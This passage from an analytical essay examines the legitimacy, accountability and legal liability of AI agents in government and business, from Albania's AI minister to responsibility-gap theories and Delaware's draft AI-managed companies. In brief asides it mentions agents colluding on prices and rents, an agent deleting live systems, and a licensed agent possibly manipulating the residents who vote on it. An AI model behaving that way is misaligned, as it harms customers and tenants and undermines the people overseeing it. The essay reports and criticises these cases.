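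These studies are older than the agents now in use, and most respondents in all three had never experienced the arrangements they were asked about. Even newer surveys with better questions would not settle whether agents have a right to rule. People can approve of a system because they don't know how it treats them, like the employees with the weaker agent in Anthropic's office market. A majority can also approve of a system that harms other people. If 90 percent of residents like the housing agents, the other 10 percent may include most of the people in hostels.

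Disapproval does not prove that a system is illegitimate either, since people may object to it because of a false rumour. Estlund's condition of general acceptability depends on whether a reasonable objection remains unanswered rather than on how many people object, so one resident can raise such an objection even if all the others disagree. Surveys are useful for finding these objections and for predicting whether people will cooperate, which affects how well a system works.

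### An AI minister in Albania

The best-known example of software holding formal office is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named to his cabinet in September 2025. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's public services website. Rama put it in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and promised that this would free public tenders from corruption.

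The legal arrangement was more modest than the title, since the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of any human oversight.

Diella's appointment is therefore weak evidence on whether software can hold an office in its own right. Formally, Rama, an elected politician, kept the authority and gave a minister's title to a tool. This is better for legitimacy than a real transfer of power, because voters can remove Rama. But that safeguard is weak if he simply approves whatever the software recommends, or if a company that loses a tender cannot find out why.

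The promise that Diella would reduce corruption justifies its role by results, so it would need evidence of results. Software that scores bids cannot accept favours from bidders, but people still decide what the state needs to buy, write the requirements and enter the bids. An official who wants a friend to win can specify a lorry that only the friend sells. Testing whether Diella reduced corruption would require comparing tenders before and after its introduction, including how many companies bid and how often the same ones won.

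### Constitutions for agents

Albania fitted software into an existing constitution, but several researchers have designed institutions for agents, partly because agents fit poorly into existing categories. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) presents the argument of Virgilio Almeida and two coauthors that agents are both institutions and actors. For example, a housing agent that ranks families acts as the official who applies the rule, and in effect it is also the rule.

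Three of the designs are fairly detailed. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides power between agents, software and people. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists sixteen institutions that a society of agents would need. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) lets people control an agent through its supply of computing power.

| | AgentCity | Sixteen institutions | Resourced Authority |
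|---|---|---|---|
| Who may vote? | Agents, one vote each | No particular electorate; the list includes a legislature | Verified people, who spend a special currency |
| Who may change the rules? | Agents, for particular tasks; people, for the constitution and procedures | People's values should limit the rules, and the rules should limit trade | The designer, for the voting thresholds; outside evaluators, for the safety limit |
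| What have the researchers tested? | Small pilots; the main experiment was still running | They used the list to assess one existing network of agents | They proved results about a mathematical model |
| Do affected people have a say? | Only as funders, owners or judges | Indirectly, through those values | Yes, for or against the agent |

AgentCity is the most complete attempt at a constitution. Agents write rules for their joint work as smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, and 60 percent of the agents must take part in the vote. Each agent ranks all the options, and the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes. Other software carries out the rule, and a panel of at least five people can freeze agents, punish their owners or amend the constitution.

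Ruan and Zhang point out that nobody can reliably read an agent's reasoning, but anyone can read a smart contract. Their design therefore does well on publicity, at least for residents who understand code, but less well on equality. Each agent must put down a deposit to register, which makes extra votes expensive, but a rich owner could still buy more influence than a poor one.

The paper's central claim is that if every agent answers to its owner, the agents as a group will behave as people want. The pricing experiments are a serious objection, since each program served its own firm faithfully and customers paid too much. An agent can be perfectly accountable to its owner while both profit at the expense of someone who owns no agent. In the housing case, landlords and the city would probably have agents, while the woman in the hostel would have to hope that one of those agents took her interests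 into account.

The panel might protect her, since its members are not allowed to own agents that take part. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 percent of the value of the agents' whole project, and conclude that it would not be profitable. But they compare the bribe only with the value of the project, and a developer who wanted the land under a housing estate could gain many times what the allocation system was worth.

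The planned experiment consists of 40 runs of 200 agents each and would test 23 preregistered hypotheses. The paper reports no results from it, only pilots with five agents. A program that follows fixed rules simulates the human judges, so even a complete success would not show whether real judges would do their job.

Carrying out a decision can be as difficult as voting on it. Nathan Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* describes Social.coop, a social media server that its members run democratically. The volunteers who maintain it are expected to do what the members decide, but sometimes they do so very slowly or not at all. Schneider proposes giving software an administrator's powers so that it can carry out the members' decisions. Similar software could have helped the agents in the mixed town, who voted to create a new resident that never appeared. In the housing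 office, it would also put a bad decision into effect before anyone reconsidered.

*Governance by Design* bases its list of institutions on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four to get sixteen institutions, including courts, schools and a legislature. He checked 64 smaller functions against the public record of OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook's agents. At most 19 percent of the 64, or about 12, existed in some form. There should also be twelve links between the main functions, and none was working.

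The list helps show what is missing. Ruan found mostly technical infrastructure, with hardly any active government and no shared values behind it. But Parsons's theory concerns what a society needs to last, and an unjust society can last for centuries. A network of agents could have all sixteen institutions and still have no right to decide where anyone lives.

Resourced Authority comes closest to giving affected people control. The paper mentions cities among the places that might adopt it. The agent has no vote and no money of its own, and its permission to operate has to be renewed regularly:

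1. Residents who benefit from the agent spend some of their governance currency to support it, and residents who are harmed by it spend theirs to stop it.
2. For each side, the software adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total.
3. If support is high enough and exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent receives computing power for the next period. More support buys more power, up to a safety limit that no vote can raise.
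4. The licence expires, and the process starts again.

Because of the square roots, the number of people on a side counts for more than the amount they spend. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each, so their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector gives 36 units, which counts as 6² = 36. The supporters win despite spending only 20 units. But if the objector could secretly pass 4 units to each of nine friends, the opposition would count as (9 × 2)² = 324 and would win. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents false identities and collusion.

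The formula keeps a rich person from dominating the vote, but it can let a contented majority outvote a small group with a serious complaint. Suppose 1,000 residents are mildly pleased with the housing agents and spend 1 unit each, while 50 families whom the agents have wrongly passed over spend 100 each. Support is (1,000 × 1)² = 1,000,000, and opposition is (50 × 10)² = 250,000. Each of the 50 families would have to spend more than 400 units to outweigh the residents who spent 1. These families need a right of appeal, because they will rarely win a vote.

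Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents whose effects people can reverse. Housing only partly qualifies, since the city can correct a ranking but cannot give back the two years a child spent in a hostel. They also identify, but do not solve, the problem that the agent could manipulate the people who vote on it. Housing agents could speed up repairs in the month before each renewal, or favour the districts where most people vote. A human government can do this too, but it seldom knows as much about each household.

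*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and proposes that each of the four act as a check on the others. The paper says that this describes what the systems do and does not make them persons. The description may help lawmakers notice where power has moved, but an actor can have a great deal of power without any right to a share in government.

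Baronchelli also wants to divide power, though for a different reason. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers the way markets divide power among institutions. When trading goes wrong, an exchange can halt it, a regulator can investigate and a court can award damages. His essay argues from this comparison rather than from a trial with agents.

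Under such an arrangement, a person could be protected without having a vote among the agents. Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by the combined result of many agents' decisions can reach a person or body with the authority to remedy the harm. For the woman in the hostel, that could be a housing tribunal with the power to open her file, overrule the ranking and give her the next flat.

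## Why responsibility is hard to place when agents act together

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, who must explain and justify its conduct and may face consequences, and a *forum*, which can question and judge it. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a minister, a journalist, a court or an audit office. A housing tribunal that can open the woman's file, question the city and give her a flat would hold the city to account in this strict sense.

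Several things that resemble accountability fall outside this definition. A city that publishes its ranking rules is transparent, but nobody in particular has to read them and pass judgement. Consulting tenants before buying the agents gives tenants a say in the decision, but accountability comes after the act. An engineer who can pause the agents controls them, but pausing them does not oblige anyone to justify a decision. The people who watched Moltbook were not a forum, because nobody had to answer them. The consequences need not be fines, and an ombudsman who can only publish findings still counts as a forum if parliament may act on them.

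A software agent in the actor's role can write an explanation, but a penalty may have no effect on it, as with the repeatedly punished Anchor in the simulated town. A person or an organisation therefore has to answer for the agent, and there are usually several candidates. One wrong ranking in the housing office may involve a company that trained the model, a contractor who set the weights, a clerk who typed in the wrong address, an officer who approved the list and the councillors who bought the system.

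Bovens discusses this difficulty, known as the *problem of many hands*, in large public bodies, where a policy crosses many desks and the people who shaped it have often left before it fails. A forum can respond in four ways:

- It can hold the organisation to account as a whole, without asking which official did what.
- It can call the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally.
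- It can pick any member and hold that person to account for everything the organisation did.
- It can judge each person by their own contribution.

Bovens considers judging each person individually the fairest way to assign responsibility. In the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, a director who ordered secret accounts did something very different from a statistician who only processed data. But this approach requires the most knowledge of who did what and what each person could have expected, and software agents make that knowledge harder to get.

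### Machines that learn after they leave the factory

Matthias (2004) largely started the philosophical debate about this difficulty with *The responsibility gap*. He begins from the common view that people are responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.

With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides control between the maker and the user. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

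Matthias argues that this division breaks down when a machine keeps learning in use. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and avoids similar ground later. One day it drives into a hole. The technician on Earth did not command it to do so, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker cannot remove them all in advance.

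A *responsibility gap* arises in these cases when nobody had enough control over a harm to be responsible for it. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to live with the gap.

Matthias's own examples suggest that the responsibility gap is older than machine learning. In one, a technician uses radio to steer a Mars vehicle that has no learning ability. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle is lost. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for that loss either, and that society bears the cost. *Responsibility gaps and technology* goes further and attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology.

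Matthias also requires very precise foresight. The lift's maker could not have known that this executive would be stuck that morning, but it could have known that a lift which learns by trial and error will sometimes leave people waiting. It could have added a rule that every call be answered within five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

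In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that calling a current agent's failure "autonomous" draws attention away from the human choices behind it. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, it uses permissions that people defined, after people designed its training and authorised its deployment.

This reply is convincing for one agent with one owner, but weaker when agents with different owners interact, because nobody authorised the combination. The two booksellers whose pricing rules produced the $23 million textbook could each have discovered the problem by checking the price, but not by inspecting their own rule.

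### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap of at least four, because "responsibility" has several meanings. The housing office could have all of them:

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because they intended the harm or could have foreseen and prevented it | A family spends an extra year in a hostel because of a combination of settings that nobody could have predicted |
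| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to those around them | An officer cannot tell a mother why the agents passed her over |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a forum | The council cannot answer the tribunal because its supplier keeps the method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who regard preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Engineers measure how fast flats fill, and nobody checks who is left out |

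The distinction is useful because the gaps need different remedies. An officer who can explain a ranking closes the gap in moral accountability even if nobody deserves blame. A payment compensates the family without explaining anything. The gap in active responsibility opens before any harm occurs, so a later inquiry cannot close it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also show that learning is only one of several causes. When a public agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. In some American states, contractors could not or would not explain errors in systems that allocated welfare benefits. Those failures arose from contracts and secrecy as much as from the software's complexity. In the housing office, an officer used to decide how much a doctor's letter should count, but now an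 engineer sets that weight as a number, and the council may not know who the engineer is.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control, as *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

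One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and its other readings suggested there was too much water. The operators therefore shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

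The pattern recurred after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose of the plane when they needed to lower it. American news reports led with the pilots' role. Airbus knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

Elish acknowledges that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she argues that accounts of the accidents often left out the designers and managers who had created the conditions for those mistakes. She chose a few famous accidents, so her article shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

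Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The public mostly blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Elish infers that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is reported immediately and when they had at least some sign of trouble.

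An officer who approves the agents' rankings could be held responsible for decisions she had no time to check. Suppose she confirms 300 allocations a day, more files than anyone could read, and one of them sends a man who uses a wheelchair to a fourth-floor flat without a lift. The word "stairs" was on page six of the file. Her name is on the form, so the city can truthfully say that a human approved the decision.

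### How much the gaps matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic and raises two challenges for those who worry about the gaps. He accepts that autonomous machines may create such gaps but argues that the gaps need not be a problem.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by the philosophers Simpson and Müller. A bridge sometimes collapses although everyone involved took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. If a new technology reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as technically feasible, its remaining accidents may be acceptable in the same way. If the old housing officers wrongly passed over 40 families a year and the agents wrongly pass over five, bringing back the officers so that there is always someone to blame would harm 35 more families a year.

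Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is mainly an objection to the wording, since Königs could speak of "harms without a culprit" instead of "responsibility gaps" and keep his argument.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that people still dispute what it means for a system that keeps changing. They add that if people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. The public may also look for a scapegoat.

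Some of these problems have remedies that do not depend on blame. A fund can compensate the families, and a city can make a supplier's payment depend on its error rate. Königs is probably right that people can tolerate a gap in culpability when these remedies work. His argument is less persuasive for gaps in explanation. After a bridge collapses, people expect an inquiry even if they do not expect a conviction, and the inquiry may prevent another collapse.

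### The accountability horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to express this debate mathematically. They present a theorem that once agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four basic conditions. They call this threshold of autonomy the accountability horizon.

The theorem applies to loops that contain at least one person and one agent. In the housing office, an officer might correct the rankings, a ranking agent might adjust to her corrections, and an offers agent might send out the flats and report the results back to her. Each participant influences the next, and the influence returns to where it started. The four conditions, or axioms, govern how to divide responsibility for an outcome:

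1. *Attributability*: only someone whose action affected the outcome may receive a share.
2. *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share may exceed the probability that they could have given the outcome in advance, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one participant must receive more than a trivial share.
4. *Completeness*: the shares must add up to exactly 1.

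Two measures describe how independent an agent is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *Executive autonomy* is the proportion of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the proportion of its beliefs, measured as information, that cannot be inferred from the supervisor's own beliefs. Multiplying the two gives the proportion of the agent's behaviour that is both unapproved and hidden. In a loop of agents, *a* is the smallest of these products and *n* is the number of participants.

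The proof then takes five steps:

1. Take an outcome that only the participants in the loop can affect. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can bear any responsibility for it.
2. To foresee the outcome, each participant has to predict an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − *a*, so all the shares together cannot exceed *n* × (1 − *a*).
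4. By completeness, the shares must add up to 1. This is possible only if *n* × (1 − *a*) is at least 1, which means that *a* is at most 1 − 1/*n*.
5. If *a* is higher than 1 − 1/*n*, no division of responsibility satisfies the axioms.

Non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

For the officer and her two agents, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or 0.667. If each agent has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, the product is 0.72, which is above the threshold. Each participant can then bear at most 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 of the responsibility, so the three can bear at most 0.84, and at least 0.16 stays unassigned.

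In this calculation, the two agents can hold shares of responsibility, although software cannot pay compensation or resign. If only the officer can answer to a forum, she can bear at most 0.28, and 0.72 stays unassigned. When only one person can answer, any value of *a* above zero leaves a remainder, because that person would have to bear all the responsibility to leave none.

Tibebu and Shemtaga apply the formula to three invented systems. A hospital loop of one doctor and two agents has a product of 0.175, below the threshold of 0.667. A group of trading agents reaches 0.621, and a moderate increase in autonomy would take it past the threshold. In the third system, officials review everything the software produces, but the software does not react to them within the same round of decisions. This system has no loop, so on this account it is governable however autonomous the software is.

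### Testing the theorem

A man drives home drunk on a trip that carries a 1 percent risk of a crash, and he crashes. He caused the crash, so he can bear a share of the responsibility under attributability. Before he set off, he could have put the probability of a crash at 0.01, so the foreseeability bound caps his share at 0.01. Even if nine other people contributed to the crash and each could foresee it equally well, the ten shares could add up to at most 0.10, but completeness requires them to add up to 1.

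The drunk driver case involves no AI and no loop, yet it already breaks the axioms. It therefore contradicts the second half of the paper's result, that an acceptable division of responsibility always exists below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof of that half requires the participants' foresight to add up to at least 1, and in this case it adds up to 0.01. They justify the requirement with a legal theory about how causes combine, but that theory does not determine how well anyone can predict the outcome.

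It is a mistake to treat the probability of a harm as a limit on responsibility for it. Most people would ask whether a drunk driver should have recognised a serious risk. If he should have, he can be fully responsible for a crash that was unlikely on any given night. Tibebu and Shemtaga support their bound with work on proportional liability, but by their own description, that work ties liability to the probability that the defendant's action *caused* the harm, not the probability that the harm would occur. The chance that a drunk driver will crash may be 1 percent, while the chance that drink caused the crash, once it has happened, may be over 90 percent.

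Step 2 of the proof has a separate error, because a limit on information does not imply a limit on predicted probability. Someone with no information about a fair coin can still give heads a probability of 0.5. If flats on the top floor go to the wrong family nine times in ten, an officer who understands nothing about the agents can foresee the next mistake with a probability of 0.9.

The paper's appendix gives the correct relationship, in which a participant's foresight is at most the outcome's base rate (how often it happens anyway) plus a term that depends on the participant's information. With no information, the limit is the base rate, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the cap of 1 − *a* does not follow.

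The cap cannot be right in general. In the worked example, it would limit the officer's probability for "the family is harmed" to 0.28. The same loop determines whether the family is *not* harmed, so the cap would limit that probability to 0.28 too. The two probabilities would then add up to at most 0.56, but they must add up to 1.

Limiting the theorem to rare harms, which really are hard to foresee, would not rescue it. The cap would then hold because the harms are rare, whether or not agents are involved, as in the drunk driver's case. The threshold of 1 − 1/*n* therefore makes no difference, since the cap fails for common harms and the axioms fail for rare ones even without AI.

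The threshold also has the strange consequence that responsibility becomes easier to place as more participants join, which is the opposite of the problem of many hands. If a fourth participant with the same limit of 0.28 joined the officer's loop, the total would rise to 1.12 and no share would be left unassigned.

The paper's simulations do not help with any of this. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random systems, and all of them fell on the side of the threshold that the theorem predicts, but the program calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that the experiments test only the model's internal consistency and that nobody has yet measured these kinds of autonomy in working systems.

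They also suggest that organisations use the threshold to check whether their accountability arrangements can work. This would be risky, because passing the check doesn't show that someone could be fully responsible for every serious error. The hospital passes easily with 0.175, but under the same axioms nobody could be fully responsible for a fatal error that happens once in 10,000 cases.

Part of the argument still holds. If each person's responsibility is limited by what they could foresee, and everyone could foresee very little, some harms will have no one fully responsible for them. This is true of committees and supply chains as well as agents, and it is essentially Matthias's responsibility gap expressed in numbers.

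The paper is also right that the effects of participants in a loop may not divide neatly. A fixed price from either bookseller would have prevented the textbook's entire price explosion. Each was therefore necessary for the whole result, and there is no natural way to divide it into shares that add up to 1. Bovens's definition does not require such shares. If two men push a car into a river and neither could have moved it alone, a court can hold each of them responsible for the whole loss.

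Tibebu and Shemtaga list three things an institution can give up: high autonomy, the link between responsibility and personal foresight, or the aim of assigning all responsibility. The list is a fair summary of the options, though their numbers do not show when an institution has to choose. They note that the contradiction disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the harm.

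### Assigning responsibility by role

Institutions often hold people responsible without requiring that they could have foreseen the harm. A minister answers to parliament for a mistake in an office she has never visited, because answering for it is part of her job. Strict liability, which does not require fault, and vicarious liability, which covers harm done by someone else, apply the same idea in law. A court or other forum can then start with a known actor and investigate the causes afterwards, so the victim does not have to wait for someone to find the faulty setting in a software agent.

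People can also accept responsibility voluntarily. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, propose that those involved take on some moral responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether certain people could do this through a speech act, such as declaring that they take responsibility. A hospital that accepts responsibility for putting a harm right gives the patient someone to question. But a company facing a large claim has good reason to stay silent, so a city should decide who will be answerable for harms before it deploys the agents.

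In the housing office, the arrangement could look like this:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city | Families and the housing tribunal | Every ranking, whatever caused the error | To correct a ranking and pay compensation |
| The supplier | The city | Faults in the model and missing records | To repair the model and reconstruct a decision |
| A named official | The council | The agents' instructions and their effects on different groups | To change the instructions or suspend the agents |

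The last column matters most. If the named official cannot read the records or change the instructions, the city has only decided in advance whom to blame. American aviation rules already assign responsibility by role. They make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Elish shows that this authority can mean little when the pilot has spent most of the flight watching an automated system.

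Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents belong to many owners. If the agents' bargaining pushes up rents, no landlord or tenant can lower the general level alone. The company that runs the marketplace is best placed to answer for the overall result, because it writes the rules and can see all the trades. Where no company runs the market, a fund paid for by the agents' owners could compensate the tenants. A regulator would still need the power to demand records from every owner, because the fund could compensate a tenant without anyone knowing why her rent had risen.

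## Who is liable in law, and companies run by software

Courts often make a person or company pay for harm without finding that anyone intended it, and sometimes without finding that anyone was careless. The rules that allow this are much older than software, and they already cover many of the cases where philosophers see a responsibility gap.

Suppose that a hotel uses an agent to buy supplies and run the boilers. One week the agent orders 4,000 towels instead of 400. The next week it overheats the water and scalds a guest. Five rules could matter:

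| Rule | Who pays | What the claimant must show | At the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The principal | The agent acted within the authority that the principal gave it or appeared to give it | The hotel pays the supplier for 4,000 towels |
| Vicarious liability | The employer | An employee did wrong in the course of work | The hotel pays if a porter drops a suitcase on a guest's foot |
| Strict liability | Whoever carries on a dangerous activity | The activity caused the harm, however careful everyone was | The hotel pays if blasting for a new cellar cracks a neighbour's wall |
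| Product liability | The manufacturer | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | The maker of the boiler software pays the scalded guest |
| Joint and several liability | Any one of several liable parties, for the whole loss | Each party is liable for the same harm | The guest collects everything from the hotel, although the software's maker is also liable |

Agency and vicarious liability fit software imperfectly because both developed around human agents. A hotel can be liable for a porter's carelessness because the porter has broken a legal duty to take care. A program has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it does no wrong for which the hotel could be liable. A court can treat the program's act as if an employee had done it, or ask whether the hotel itself was careless in choosing and checking the program.

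Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the full loss from any one of the liable parties. If the guest's loss is €90,000 and the software's maker is bankrupt, the hotel pays all €90,000 and may recover nothing from the maker. The guest does not have to wait while the two argue about their shares.

All five rules hold a person or a company liable. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), this is how the law currently deals with systems that nobody can jail: it ties each of their actions to a legal person, and every legal person ultimately has humans behind it.

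### A chatbot that promised a refund

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

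Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

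The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The fault belonged to the company as a whole, so nobody had to identify the engineer who built the chatbot or explain why it gave the wrong answer. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple, since one company owned the website, wrote the policy and kept the money.

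California has since barred a similar defence. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. The law does not create a new claim, so the injured person still has to show that the defendant is liable under some other rule.

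### Software as a product

Product liability is the most promising of the older rules for injuries, because it can apply even when no one was careless. According to a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, strict liability for defective products is fair where a technology is mostly predictable, but machine learning is a harder case. Unpredictability can also be an argument for strict liability. The law imposes strict liability on people who use explosives because care does not make explosives safe, and a company at least chooses to sell an unpredictable machine.

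The European Union has moved some way towards this second view. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain covered by the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software by itself was a product.

The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server. It does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that appear after the sale as long as it still controls the product, for example by sending updates. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. The maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lift therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that the lift had changed since it left the factory.

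The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. If several businesses are liable, each is liable for the whole loss.

In most cases, a manufacturer can still use the traditional defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If it proves this, it avoids liability, which could reopen much of the liability gap for agents whose makers cannot fully explain them.

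A larger limit is that the directive covers only certain kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. The scalded guest could claim, but the hotel could not claim for the towels, nor Moffatt for his fare. Nor could a tenant whose rent rises because agents have learned not to undercut one another. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, so these losses are still left to contract law, competition law and national negligence rules.

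### Organisations run by code

Someone with a claim against a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) may not know whom to sue. A DAO is a group that decides by voting with digital tokens and keeps its rules in programs on a blockchain. Many DAOs never registered a company, and some of their founders hoped that a regulator would find nobody to hold responsible.

The company bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In 2021, its founders handed control to a DAO, later called Ooki, and suggested to its community that this would protect the business from regulators. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the United States, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000. It also sued the DAO as an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people who pursue a common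 purpose without forming a company. The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted.

The agency delivered its court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so in June 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website to close. The court thus accepted, without opposition from the DAO, the theory that a DAO is an association that can be sued. The judgment was against the group, and the court did not decide whether an individual voter would have to pay.

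The case over Lido, a service through which people lock up the cryptocurrency ether to earn rewards, tested a theory that was more dangerous for members. Andrew Samuels, an investor who lost money on Lido's tokens, claimed that Lido had sold them without the registration that American securities law requires. In November 2024, another federal judge in California ruled that Lido could be a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they don't mean to, and every partner is jointly and severally liable for its debts.

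The judge kept three large investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido. The judge dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not describe comparable involvement. The ruling decided whether the case could go ahead, not whether any of the firms owed Samuels money.

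Both theories tie liability to taking part, so a token holder who votes on a safety measure may become liable, while one who ignores every vote is probably safe. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to the Ooki case partly for this reason. The theories also depend on finding people who took part. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), a proposal for checking the identity of people, companies and machines, classifies an unregistered DAO of this kind as a machine attached to the people who control it. If agents held the tokens and cast the votes, a court would have to look for the agents' owners.

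Some legislatures have given DAOs a way to avoid becoming partnerships by accident. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a DAO can register as a limited liability company in Wyoming or become a legal person in the Marshall Islands. Limited liability means the owners can lose what they put into the company but do not normally have to pay its debts with their own money.

### Delaware's plan for companies managed by agents

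Delaware may extend this protection to companies that an agent manages. More than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies have their legal home there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). After the state's legislature passed a resolution on the subject, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which chosen businesses operate under relaxed rules. The resulting draft of 2 June, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

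An AIC has a single owner, called its member. The member chooses an agent as manager, and the agent runs the business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent must record every action it takes. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

The member does not have to be human, and under the rules of the trial it would be an ordinary company, because only organisations can apply. The applicant names an individual as its contact, the member has a human representative, and a Delaware office with a human officer accepts legal papers. The draft does not make any of these people liable for what the agent does merely because they hold the post.

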